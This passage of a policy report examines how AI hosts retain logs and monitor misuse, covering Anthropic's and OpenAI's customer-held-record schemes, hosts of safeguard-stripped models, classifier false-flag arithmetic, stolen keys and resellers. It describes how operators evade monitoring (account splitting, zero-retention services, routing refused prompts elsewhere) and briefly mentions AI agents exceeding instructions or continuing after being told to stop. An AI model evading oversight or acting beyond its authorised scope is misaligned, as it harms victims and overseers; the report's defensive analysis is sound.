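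Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. A customer that chooses customer-owned storage but not fully automated review presumably stays under Anthropic's normal procedure, in which a small group of approved reviewers may read flagged text. Anthropic records each reading in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

Anthropic doesn't charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing, reading, writing and moving the data. The customer also needs people to handle the alerts, which is now the job of its security team, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

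Private Safety Processing works similarly until the system finds something. The customer then receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI staff can't read the text behind the alert unless the customer shares it, for example to appeal a suspension.

OpenAI's documentation from late November lists two versions of Private Safety Processing. With zero data retention (ZDR), the customer must provide the storage. With Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted text on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI can impose Private Retention by notifying a customer in writing that a model is ineligible for ZDR for them. For at least some services, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests.

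The table shows how these arrangements differ for customers who buy directly from the developer.

| Arrangement | Who stores the text | Who receives a flag | Who may read flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, normally up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI, flagged text only | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer's staff |
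| OpenAI, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, encrypted | The customer in full; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer's staff; OpenAI's only if the law requires it |
| Anthropic, default for covered models | Anthropic, at least 30 days | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic, EFS with all options on | The customer | The customer | The customer's staff |

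By December, both systems were in use, though neither was open to everyone. OpenAI began rolling out Private Safety Processing on September 22, according to Convective. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on November 24 that EFS had entered public beta. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists EFS as available through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, with Microsoft Foundry to follow. A company that uses Fable 5.2 without EFS or the temporary ZDR option is still subject to the 30-day rule.

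How much misuse these systems catch is unknown. Neither company's announcement compares the abuse found by linking requests with the abuse found by checking them individually. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible because security teams have worked from derived signals for a generation, but thinks the hard part will be verifying what the signals mean.

### Retention on the large clouds

Many companies use Claude through a cloud provider, and the service they choose determines who holds their prompts and outputs. On Amazon Bedrock, customers must turn on retention before they can use a covered model, and the retained text stays with AWS. Google Cloud has the same requirement and keeps the text in its own systems. On Claude Platform on AWS, which is separate from Bedrock, Anthropic holds the text under the same controls as on its own API. An investigator seeking an AWS customer's records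 therefore needs to know which of the two AWS services the customer used.

Microsoft Foundry applies one retention setting to a whole Azure subscription, so a customer with zero data retention (ZDR) has to create a second subscription to use a covered model. The customer's other work stays under the old terms. On all of these platforms, older Claude models stay under the retention terms the customer already had.

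Under EFS on Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the automated monitoring, and the data never leaves the provider's environment. Anthropic designed the safeguards but doesn't operate them there.

The 30-day rule applies to particular Claude models on any platform that offers them, but not to other models on the same cloud. A customer who imports a stripped open-weight model into Bedrock does not have to keep records of its use for Anthropic, even if the same customer must keep 30 days of its conversations with Fable. OpenAI's terms likewise cover only its own API, so neither company's rules require a host of stripped models to keep anything.

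### Hosts of stripped models

Hosts of models stripped of safeguards can advertise that they keep no records. Featherless, whose catalogue listed 781 "uncensored" models in July 2026, calls its no-logging policy the usual reason to choose a provider carefully for uncensored use. Its chat plan costs $25 a month for unlimited tokens, so it may not need to count usage in detail to bill customers.

The models Featherless recommends for security work include Qwythos, a small model with nine billion weights. Its maker trained it on 500 million tokens of output from Claude Mythos and Fable. Prompts sent directly to Fable are subject to 30 days' retention by default, but the same prompts sent to Qwythos on Featherless are not. A developer's retention rule for its own models doesn't cover other models trained on their output. Qwythos is unlikely to be a good substitute for Fable, though, because it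 is far smaller than the open models that did well in hacking tests.

Abliteration.ai doesn't store prompts or outputs, but it does keep token counts, timestamps, error codes and billing references, according to *Data Handling at abliteration.ai* (2026). It typically keeps these for as long as the account exists, plus any period the law requires. Its optional Policy Gateway records decisions, such as whether it allowed a request, but not the request itself.

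If the bank from the earlier example sent the phishing email to Abliteration.ai, the company could look up which accounts were active when the email might have been written, but there could be hundreds. The company does not list classifier results among the data it keeps for ordinary customers, so it would have no fraud flags to narrow the search. Customers can also ask it to delete their accounts and billing records, except those it must keep by law, so a fraudster who acted quickly might erase much of the remaining evidence.

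The same document, last updated in January, also says that the company does not share customers' content with anyone, but by May the company was sending attached images and the accompanying text to a classifier run by OpenAI. OpenAI's documentation lists no retention for its standard moderation service, so OpenAI may well not have stored the text, even though the company shared it. A customer with confidential material needs to ask about sharing and storage separately.

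Such a host can have legitimate reasons to keep nothing. A company that tests its clients' defences may send the model details of flaws that nobody has fixed yet, along with working code to exploit them. A month of these prompts would be very valuable to a thief, and a rogue employee of the host could easily misuse them. Like the case for selling stripped models, these arguments apply mainly to professional customers.

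Outsiders can't easily check a host's promise about how long it keeps prompts and outputs, so customers normally have to trust it unless the host uses sealed hardware, like the system that serves DuckDuckGo's two open-weight models. Sealed hardware makes the promise more believable, but it also prevents the host from reading a suspicious conversation when it has good reason to.

### Confidentiality against investigation

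Deleting text sooner reduces how much a thief can take in a breach. Suppose a hospital sends a model 2,000 prompts a day, many of them about patients. If the host keeps text for 30 days, a thief who breaks in can take about 60,000 prompts at once. If the host keeps text for three days, the thief can take about 6,000, and with ZDR, only those the host is processing at the time. A thief who stays in the system could still collect new prompts as they arrive.

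Contracts and professional rules matter as much as the risk of theft. When a company lets a new supplier hold sensitive data, it may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. Some firms must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal documents, unpublished financial information or drug safety reports. An approved reviewer at Anthropic might have no right to read this material, however careful and honest they are. Encryption doesn't solve this if the host holds the keys, because the host can still decrypt the data.

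Some attacks, however, are spread across tasks and sessions. Pogorelec cites a September report in which Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent assigned parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next. A classifier that saw each task alone would have had far less evidence of the attack. The example comes from Anthropic, which wanted the records, but OpenAI described the problem in much the same way while advertising the opposite policy.

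Monitoring can also serve the customer's interest. Anthropic says that some misuse involved credentials stolen from its business customers, and a sudden change in an account's behaviour may be the only sign of such a theft. If the host keeps no text under zero data retention (ZDR) and the customer stores none either, the customer might discover the theft from its bill but never learn what the thief did.

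Thirty days is also short for an investigation. If an attack lasts ten days and the victim complains 25 days after it ends, the host still has text from only about the last five days of the attack. The early requests, in which the attacker may have named the target or explained the aim, are gone. A longer period would help in such cases, but it would expose every innocent customer for longer.

A host can keep text from flagged requests longer than other text. Suppose it handles a million requests a day and its classifier flags 0.5% of them. If it kept everything for 30 days, it would hold 30 million requests at any time. If it kept everything for three days and only the flagged requests for 30, it would hold about 3.1 million. The three days would give it a chance to link related requests and deal with urgent complaints.

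This approach fails when the classifier misses abuse. The host could answer the bank that complained after 19 days only if the email had been flagged. Even so, this looks like a sensible compromise for a host of stripped models, because it could identify at least some abusers while keeping little of its honest customers' work. It would be better if the host also encrypted the text, let staff open only flagged conversations and logged each time they did. The host could no longer advertise zero retention and would probably lose some customers as a result, including security firms with strict clients and people who want to misuse the models.

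### When the customer is the abuser

Both EFS and Private Safety Processing rely on someone at the customer wanting to stop the abuse. That is a reasonable assumption at a large bank, where the likely culprits are a dishonest employee, a thief with a stolen key or an AI agent that has gone beyond its instructions. The bank's security team has good reason to investigate all three. It also knows things the developer doesn't, such as whether the employee who asked for an exploit works in the testing department.

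In EFS as Anthropic describes it, flags go directly to the customer, whose own staff take over, even if the customer is the one committing the crime. A fraudulent company could ignore the Safety Case or use it to learn what the system notices. It also controls the storage and the keys, so by the time the police asked for the text, it could have deleted the files or destroyed the key needed to read them.

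OpenAI's version works better here, because OpenAI receives the category and severity of an alert whatever the customer does. It could suspend an account after several severe alerts for cyberattacks without reading any of the text, but it would be relying on its classifier's judgement. An innocent customer could clear its name by sharing the relevant conversations, which a guilty one would refuse to do. But a law firm might also have to refuse, because the conversations contain its clients' secrets. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of guilt, and OpenAI may have to choose between suspending an innocent customer and letting a guilty one continue. Gogia thinks ZDR moves the burden of investigation to the customer without removing it, and a dishonest customer will not investigate.

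Anthropic still has some protection against a dishonest customer under EFS. Its live classifiers can block individual requests, and its usage policy still applies. Much of the protection comes from how both companies choose who gets these arrangements, because a criminal group would find it harder to pass for an established bank than to open an ordinary account.

A host of stripped models could copy the technical design, but it would be nearly useless without the selection of customers. If customers need only an email address to sign up, a fraudster could keep their own logs and no one else would review them. Customer-held records make sense when the host has verified its customers and has some leverage over them, such as a contract that requires them to produce the text when a serious complaint arrives. For other customers, the host has to keep some text itself or do without the evidence.

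## Monitoring traffic and where it misses misuse

Nobody can read ten million requests, so hosts that keep records use automated checks to pick out suspicious requests for people to judge.

### From single requests to groups of accounts

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers that label each prompt and each answer. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over abuse of the company's Azure cloud, describes such a system on the service Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. Several classifiers checked for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rated each as safe, low, medium or high. The service held back each section of an answer until the classifiers had checked it, then released it or returned an error. Customers could choose to get the answer immediately and have it checked afterward, which is faster, but the user may read harmful text before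 a classifier flags it.

A classifier finds only what its categories cover. A polite email asking someone to confirm their bank details contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm, so a filter with only those categories would pass it. Some subjects are also hard to classify from text alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two research projects on toxins that its biology classifier mostly let through, because the same work could lead to painkillers or to poisons. Anthropic banned the accounts because their owners were evading its ban on use from certain countries.

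Account-level monitoring adds up what the classifiers find. Microsoft looked at how often and how severely a customer's traffic set off its classifiers. Anthropic gives some accounts a risk score out of 100. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that up to 35 points reflect the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 how much the model could help, and up to 30 the actual or possible damage. Guru, Moix and Klein scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026.

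The number of attack techniques an account used and technical skill were both only weakly related to risk. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the account's risk score, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. The group behind a spying campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 got the maximum score with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts had used more.

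The best marker was a request for help moving between machines inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that made such requests averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Part of that gap exists because the scoring gives such activity extra weight. Still, it makes sense for a host to review an account working inside a live network sooner than one that asks for many kinds of code.

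A host can also link accounts that share payment details, internet addresses or unusual wording. Links between a customer's activities outside the service help too. Anthropic connected about 70 seemingly independent news websites to one account run by a French advertising agency because the sites shared infrastructure.

People then review what the automated checks flag, and sometimes they find much more than the flag showed. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would make chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Investigators looked closer because the application described the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude from countries where Anthropic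 offers no service.

### What changes when the model no longer refuses

An ordinary model refuses some harmful requests, and a host can count those refusals as a warning sign. An account with 40 refusals in an evening stands out even if the classifier missed half of its requests. The host loses this signal with a fully stripped model, which refuses nothing.

Lin and colleagues measured compliance rates of 23% for ordinary models and 69% for uncensored ones, which suggests how much a host loses when it serves an uncensored model. Suppose each kind of model receives 1,000 harmful requests and the classifier catches half. If flags and refusals are independent, the ordinary model answers about 115 of the requests that the classifier missed, and the uncensored model answers about 345. The host can also count about 770 refusals from the ordinary model, but only 310 from the uncensored one. In practice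 the gap between 115 and 345 is probably smaller, because a request worded innocently enough to pass the classifier is also more likely to get past a model's refusals.

The host therefore needs a separate classifier that hasn't had its safeguards stripped. Using the stripped model to check its own traffic would be cheap, and it may well still recognise harmful requests, since abliteration leaves most of its knowledge in place. But abliteration also made models' assessments of Warsaw stocks more optimistic, so a host can't assume that a stripped model still judges danger as it did before.

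The timing of a classifier's flag also matters more when a model's safeguards have been stripped. An ordinary model refuses many of the prompts that a classifier flags, so a late flag often does no harm. A stripped model answers nearly all of them, so a classifier that runs only after the answer has gone out lets the host record the harm but not prevent it.

Abliteration.ai's *Security & Privacy* (2026) lists limits on request rates, checks on requests before processing, and round-the-clock monitoring for outages and anomalies. These measures can reveal a runaway program or a sudden jump in use, but they mostly protect the service and its customers. The company does not list a classifier for harmful text among them, although it has used a filter on requests with images.

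### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false flags when misuse is rare. Suppose a host handles 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would then flag 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

- True flags: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- False flags: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
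- Share of flags that are right: 95 ÷ 10,095 ≈ 0.9%

One person spending two minutes on each flag would need about 336 hours, or more than eight working weeks, to review them all. A host that automatically suspended accounts after one flag would act on about 100 innocent requests for every malicious one.

A classifier that caught every malicious request would add only five true flags. Reducing false flags would help far more, but for half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 100,000 innocent requests.

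The share of flags that are correct also depends heavily on how common misuse is, and misuse may well be more common on services that host stripped models. The operators of the hidden biology platform, for example, built a system that sent questions Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. If one request in 1,000 were malicious instead of one in 100,000, the same classifier would produce 9,500 true flags and about 9,990 false ones, so nearly half of its flags would be correct.

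Wrongly flagging only 0.1% of innocent requests is probably too optimistic for a host with many security customers, whose honest work looks suspicious. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, the share of flags that are correct would drop to about 9%.

### Requiring several flags per account

A host can reduce false alarms by waiting until an account has three flags before anyone reviews it. The chance of reaching three is:

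P(3 or more) = 1 − P(0) − P(1) − P(2)

An ordinary account that sends 100 requests, each with a 0.1% chance of a false flag, has about a 1.5 in 10,000 chance of getting at least three flags. If the classifier catches each malicious request only half the time, an account that sends 10 of them gets at least three flags about 95% of the time, because only 56 of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of hits and misses contain fewer than three hits.

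Suppose the 10 million requests come from 100,000 accounts with 100 requests each, and that ten abusive accounts sent the 100 malicious requests. The host would flag about 15 innocent accounts and nine or ten abusive ones. Nearly 40% of the flagged accounts would be abusive, even though the classifier misses half the malicious requests. At half an hour per account, a reviewer could check them all in about 12 hours.

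The threshold has to depend on how many requests an account makes. An account that makes 1,000 innocent requests has an 8% chance of reaching three false flags, and one that makes 10,000 is almost certain to. A host could instead count flags per thousand requests, or apply the rule to a fixed number of recent requests. The host also needs a separate rule for the most serious subjects, because someone who asks only two questions about a biological weapon will never reach three flags.

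All these figures assume that the classifier's errors are independent, so a mistake on one request doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. This assumption fails for security researchers, whose work is flagged repeatedly for the same reason. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 accounts belong to researchers who each send 20 requests about exploits, and each request has a 30% chance of a false flag. About 96% of these researchers would reach three flags, slightly more than the 95% of abusive accounts. The host would also flag around 480 researchers, and only about 2% of flagged accounts would be abusive. Some attackers will pose as researchers, so the flag count alone can't separate the two groups.

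Misses can also be correlated. If the classifier handles an attacker's subject or language badly, it may miss all ten requests. In the extreme case, it would catch every request from half of the attackers and none from the other half. It would still catch 50% of malicious requests overall, but only 50% of the abusive accounts would reach three flags, compared with 95% if misses were independent.

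### Missing records

A host that keeps no records may have flags or complaints but no text to check them against. The hidden biology platform used a service with zero data retention (ZDR), which Anthropic says hid the platform's content. Its developers also used Claude through other accounts not covered by ZDR, and Anthropic seems to have learned much of what it knows about them from those accounts. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the operator regained access within days, and the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with ZDR.

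A host can apply the three-flag rule without keeping any text, because the rule uses only an account number, a time and a label. To check whether the flags are right, the host can ask the customer to explain, or use one of the newer arrangements in which the customer keeps the text.

### Harm spread over requests, accounts and hosts

Sometimes every request in a misuse operation looks harmless. A studio in China used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these profiles talking to at least 25,000 people, with Claude handling about 2.36 million messages. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money.

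The signs were outside the conversations, in the apps' advertising and the number of profiles. A host can partly make up for this by reviewing its largest customers' products as well as their prompts, and by sampling traffic across many sessions. According to OpenAI, linking interactions also helps because an AI agent may keep acting after someone has told it to stop. A classifier given only the later action cannot take that order into account.

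An operator can also spread requests across many accounts so that none looks busy. According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than six requests per account per day. Alibaba, another Chinese developer, had two main pools of accounts and shifted its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic competes with both companies, but the average per account doesn't depend on who ran the accounts.

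Such networks show up as many new accounts with similar payment details, connections or prompts. Anthropic uses such metadata to trace accounts to an organisation so it can act against them all together. A host has to treat these links as reasons to investigate, not as proof, because hundreds of unrelated students may share a university's internet address.

A host may see only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some groups use different models at different stages of their work. An earlier edition (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. The dating studio also used one company's model to suggest replies for its human employees and another's to make profile pictures.

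A host may notice that a customer keeps producing material for use elsewhere, but many honest customers do the same. Sharing findings helps. Anthropic, for example, passed details of the dating studio to the other companies involved. Sharing works best once someone has confirmed the abuse, because a host can't reasonably send a customer's prompts to its competitors on a vague suspicion. A router that handles all of a customer's requests could link them more easily, but some routers, such as OpenRouter, don't store the text by default.

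### Stolen credentials and the Storm-2139 case

If a thief uses a customer's API key, the host's records list the customer as the user. Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 is the best-documented example. Microsoft noticed in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, and it sued in December, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. The group had collected the keys from public websites where customers had exposed them.

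Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the software, providers, who adapted it and supplied it to others, often at several price levels, and users. The users mainly made sexual images, many of celebrities who had not consented. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft alleges in its complaint that the network produced thousands of harmful images with OpenAI's DALL·E image model.

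In a lawsuit, Microsoft alleges that the group broke into accounts and got around the safeguards, but not that it changed the model's weights. If the allegations are accurate, the case is evidence about misuse of an unmodified model.

Azure already had classifiers on prompts and outputs, monitoring for patterns of abuse, and rules about which customers could use the service. Checking customers did little good once someone else had an approved customer's key. Microsoft also lists three users who got in unlawfully but did not seem to make anything that broke its content rules. A content classifier would have had nothing to flag, because the only violation was unauthorized use of the account.

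AI agents can do far more damage with a stolen key. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, and broke into at least 14. Anthropic says the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys, so the activist's traffic was mixed with the key owners'. In a separate case, criminals used one company's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Claude was unmodified in both cases, and the keys came from customers' systems, not Anthropic's.

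Stolen access tends to show up as a change in how an account is used, such as new subjects, unfamiliar locations, activity at odd hours or a much larger bill. A host can compare each account with its own history, which works better for a payroll program that sends the same kind of request every day than for a company whose 5,000 employees ask about many different things. Spending caps and keys that work for only one project limit the damage. The host also needs a quick way to warn the owner, who may know immediately that the traffic isn't theirs.

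### Resellers that hide the end user

Anthropic investigated an account that exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days on behalf of more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for work on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifier did not block the work, which focused on weakening a virus and could be used for good or harm. Anthropic could learn almost nothing from the account about who was making the request.

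A dishonest reseller's account often contains a mix of subjects, languages and writing styles, but so does the account of any popular writing assistant. An honest reseller, however, can usually identify which requests come from the same user and stop serving anyone who breaks the rules.

Mixing users together also makes the three-flag rule unreliable. A thousand innocent people who send ten requests each will almost certainly produce three false flags between them, and a dangerous user's three flags will be hard to notice among everyone else's. The reseller can attach a stable code to each user's requests so that the host can count flags per user, but this works only if the reseller assigns the codes honestly. Anthropic can also demand proof of identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale, and it bans accounts that don't provide that proof.

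People who write prompts may not know which host receives them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's customers believed Kimi was answering when their requests were going to Claude. A host that finds a worrying prompt in such an account can therefore easily blame the wrong person.

### Weights taken off the platform

After a customer downloads a model, the host can't see how anyone uses that copy. The only sign of misuse may be a drop in the customer's traffic, but traffic would also drop if an honest company moved the model to its own servers. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to five other leading platforms.

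A host that trains models can screen them before allowing downloads, or serve risky ones only through its API. Once a model is in circulation, somebody has to look for misuse from the outside. Lin and colleagues searched seven directories of AI tools and found 188 web applications offering 543 models, 173 of which they confirmed were uncensored. This kind of search can find a criminal service that advertises for customers, but not someone running the same model privately.

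### What developers' threat reports show about detection

The large developers regularly publish cases of misuse that they have stopped. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026, ranging from fraud and spying to weapons development. The misuse involved unmodified Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found only one case on Fable or Mythos, in which someone copied a model's abilities without permission.

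OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. Both used ChatGPT, whose users cannot change its weights, so they did not involve modified models either. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian campaign ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The centre hired local people who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and much of what it published was their own research. Monitoring ChatGPT alone would have revealed little about that part of the campaign.

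Google's latest *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), Google's post about the report, describes a shift towards autonomous attacks. Google runs Gemini itself and keeps the weights, so attackers who use Gemini have not stripped its safeguards. The other companies' tools could include modified models.

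Google also has evidence that most hosts lack, from its Mandiant team, which helps organisations after a break-in. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on Mandiant's work. An investigation that starts with the victim can uncover an attack whatever model the attacker used, including a stripped one on a private machine. Google has separately reported finding an exploit for a previously unknown flaw before the attacker could use it widely. It believes the attacker developed the exploit with AI, but that alone doesn't show whether the model was modified.

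The cases came to light in quite different ways.

| Case | What brought it to light | Was the model modified? |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 (Microsoft) | Microsoft noticed illicit use of customers' keys | No, as Microsoft describes it |
| Hidden biology platform (Anthropic) | A classifier blocked a request and investigators followed it up | No |
| Russian propaganda on a Central African radio station (Anthropic) | An outside research group sent a tip | No |
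| Fake Israel-based think tank run from Russia (OpenAI) | An inquiry into AI-generated social media posts grew wider | No |
| Exploit for an unknown flaw (Google) | Google's own search for threats | Unclear |

The radio operation used Claude every day to write its content, yet Anthropic first identified the network because researchers who study the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, got in touch. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) likewise describes an inquiry that began with social media posts and ended with a website of copied academic work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists outside partners and public sources alongside its own detection tools. A host can cheaply get some of the same benefit by publishing an address for complaints and having someone read them.

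Finding a campaign can also take time. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, traces an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning back to the first week of July. The attackers manipulated their exchanges with the models without breaking into OpenAI's stored data, so an alarm for stolen files would not have caught them.

Published cases include only the misuse that someone found, so they can't show what share of attackers a developer misses. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are its most notable and novel, not typical ones. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts, chosen from a larger group because investigators had enough detail about them. The share of these accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection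 may explain some of the increase.

A host can estimate how much misuse it misses by having testers send harmful requests from ordinary-looking accounts. If its classifiers flag 140 of 200 such requests, they catch about 70% (64% to 76%, allowing for chance). If reviewers then confirm that 70 flagged requests in a month of real traffic were malicious, the true number is probably nearer 100. That estimate holds only if real attackers behave like the testers, and careful ones will be harder to catch.

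## Telling malicious use from legitimate security research

A host can learn from a flag that a request looks dangerous, but not why someone sent it. Suppose a customer asks how an attacker would exploit CVE-2016-5399, a flaw in the programming language PHP that is listed under that number in a public catalogue of security flaws. PHP mishandles an error while reading compressed data and can then write past the end of a block of memory. An administrator might ask because her company still runs an old version and she has to decide whether to patch it tonight, while a thief might ask because he has found a server running that version. They could send identical requests, and the same explanation would help them both.

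### What the text of a request shows

The text of a request is a better guide to how much harm an answer could do. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) made three requests from each of 430 vulnerable programs: to find and explain the flaw, to write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real), and to write a working exploit. For the PHP flaw, the explanation describes the faulty error handling, the proof of concept makes PHP crash, and the exploit gives the attacker a command line on the server.

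Some proofs of concept are much closer to an exploit than others. Three security experts rated each one from 1 (shows only that someone can trigger the flaw) to 4 (achieves an attacker's aim with trivial changes at most). Saebo and colleagues then tested whether higher-rated proofs of concept helped a DeepSeek model more. Given proofs of concept rated 4, the model built working exploits for 26 of 27 flaws, compared with 15 without them. Given those rated 3, it built exploits for 17 of 24 flaws, compared with 14 without them.

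A host could therefore explain flaws to anyone and ask for more evidence before it helps with exploits or the riskier proofs of concept. But experts often disagree about which proofs of concept are riskier. Pairs of experts gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time, and in about 18% of cases one rated a proof of concept 2 or lower while the other rated it 3 or higher. The rating also measures danger rather than purpose, and the administrator may need a proof of concept rated 4 to check that her patch works.

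A customer's stated purpose is poor evidence, even though claiming to be a researcher more than doubled compliance in Tech Against Terrorism's test. Saebo and colleagues found less consistent effects when they added one of four explanations to 50 tasks, such as a lab assignment or a penetration test for a client. Three of the five models changed little. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of risky requests without an explanation and between 20.8% and 50.6% with one. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, but it helped with fewer safe ones, down from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%.

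### Evidence beyond the text

Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted access programmes, which loosen restrictions on security work for verified users. Their entry rules show what evidence large developers accept.

A verified identity proves that a real person is using an account. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* asks individuals for a physical government document and may ask for a live selfie. This takes an honest applicant a few minutes and makes it harder for banned users to return. But criminals can also pass the check with their own documents. The host or a contractor has to protect the identity documents it stores, and researchers who publish under a pseudonym may choose not to apply. Verified accounts are also worth stealing, so OpenAI requires individuals to register a physical security key, and Anthropic requires organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days.

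An employer has contracts and a reputation to lose, and the host can call its security team about a strange request. It is easy to look up a company in a public register. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. But registering a company is cheap, so a patient attacker can set one up. Even at a genuine firm, one employee may be misusing the account.

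The most direct evidence of legitimate research is proof of authority over the target, because security testers are paid to carry out attacks that would usually be crimes without the owner's permission. A host can ask the customer for the agreement with the client, then call the client on a number the host found independently. If the target is a website, the host can ask the customer to publish a code there. These checks take time on every job, and a client may not want an AI company to know that a test is coming. They can also fail, since a customer can forge an agreement, and an intruder who already controls a website could publish the code. Some research, such as studying a program on one's own laptop, has no outside target.

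Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to check each job in advance. Anthropic asks a company's own red team to confirm that someone with authority approves every test beforehand. OpenAI makes users responsible for working only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

A declared scope lists the systems, dates and methods of a test. It proves nothing by itself, but the host can compare it with what the account does. If a tester declares a two-week test of one bank and the account then asks for help inside a hospital's network, then the tester, a thief with the tester's key or an AI agent has gone outside the scope. Professionals have usually agreed a scope with their client already, so declaring it takes almost no extra work. The comparison fails if the prompts leave out the target's name, because the host sees only the text, not the network. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published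 on November 5, 2026, announces a model that the company trained to stay within the scope researchers set. This should help with stray agents, but the model cannot verify that the person who set the scope had the right to do so.

An account's behaviour over several months is harder to fake than a document. A tester's attack should end in a report to the client, while a thief's is more likely to end with stolen data. To see the difference, the host has to keep some text and pay people to read it, and this doesn't help with new accounts. Some testers also deliberately copy a known criminal group's methods to see whether the client would notice. Until they report, their traffic may look the same as a real attack, which is also why hosts repeatedly flag honest researchers by mistake.

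The last kind of evidence is a customer's own log of who ran what against which system. The host can inspect this log after a complaint. An honest firm can use it to clear its name quickly, and it may deter a dishonest employee. The log will contain details of clients' unpatched flaws, so it needs careful protection. Its reliability also depends on the customer, who could delete or rewrite entries before handing it over.

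Combining checks stops more dishonest applicants than relying on one, but each extra check turns away some honest ones. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with exploits and 50 of them are dishonest. An identity check passes 95% of the honest applicants and half of the dishonest ones. A call to a past client then passes 80% of the remaining honest applicants and 10% of the remaining dishonest ones.

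- Honest applicants approved: 950 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 722
- Dishonest applicants approved: 50 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 2.5

In this example, which uses invented rates, two checks reduce the dishonest share from 5% to about 0.3%, but the host turns away 228 honest applicants, nearly a quarter of them. A well-funded group would pass both checks far more often than a petty criminal. A host can ease the trade-off by giving people who fail the second check limited access instead of none.

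### Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes

Both companies use tiers in this way. Anthropic began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains that the aim was to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic expanded its verification programme to three tiers in October. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two.

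| Tier | Who can apply | What it opens | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Malware analysis, incident response, checking whether a flaw is real | Identity or business check, description of the work, secure sign-in |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | The above, plus background checks, controlled devices and proof of professional testing |
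| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised testing of systems such as power grids and flight systems | The above, plus authority to test such systems and a review with the US government |
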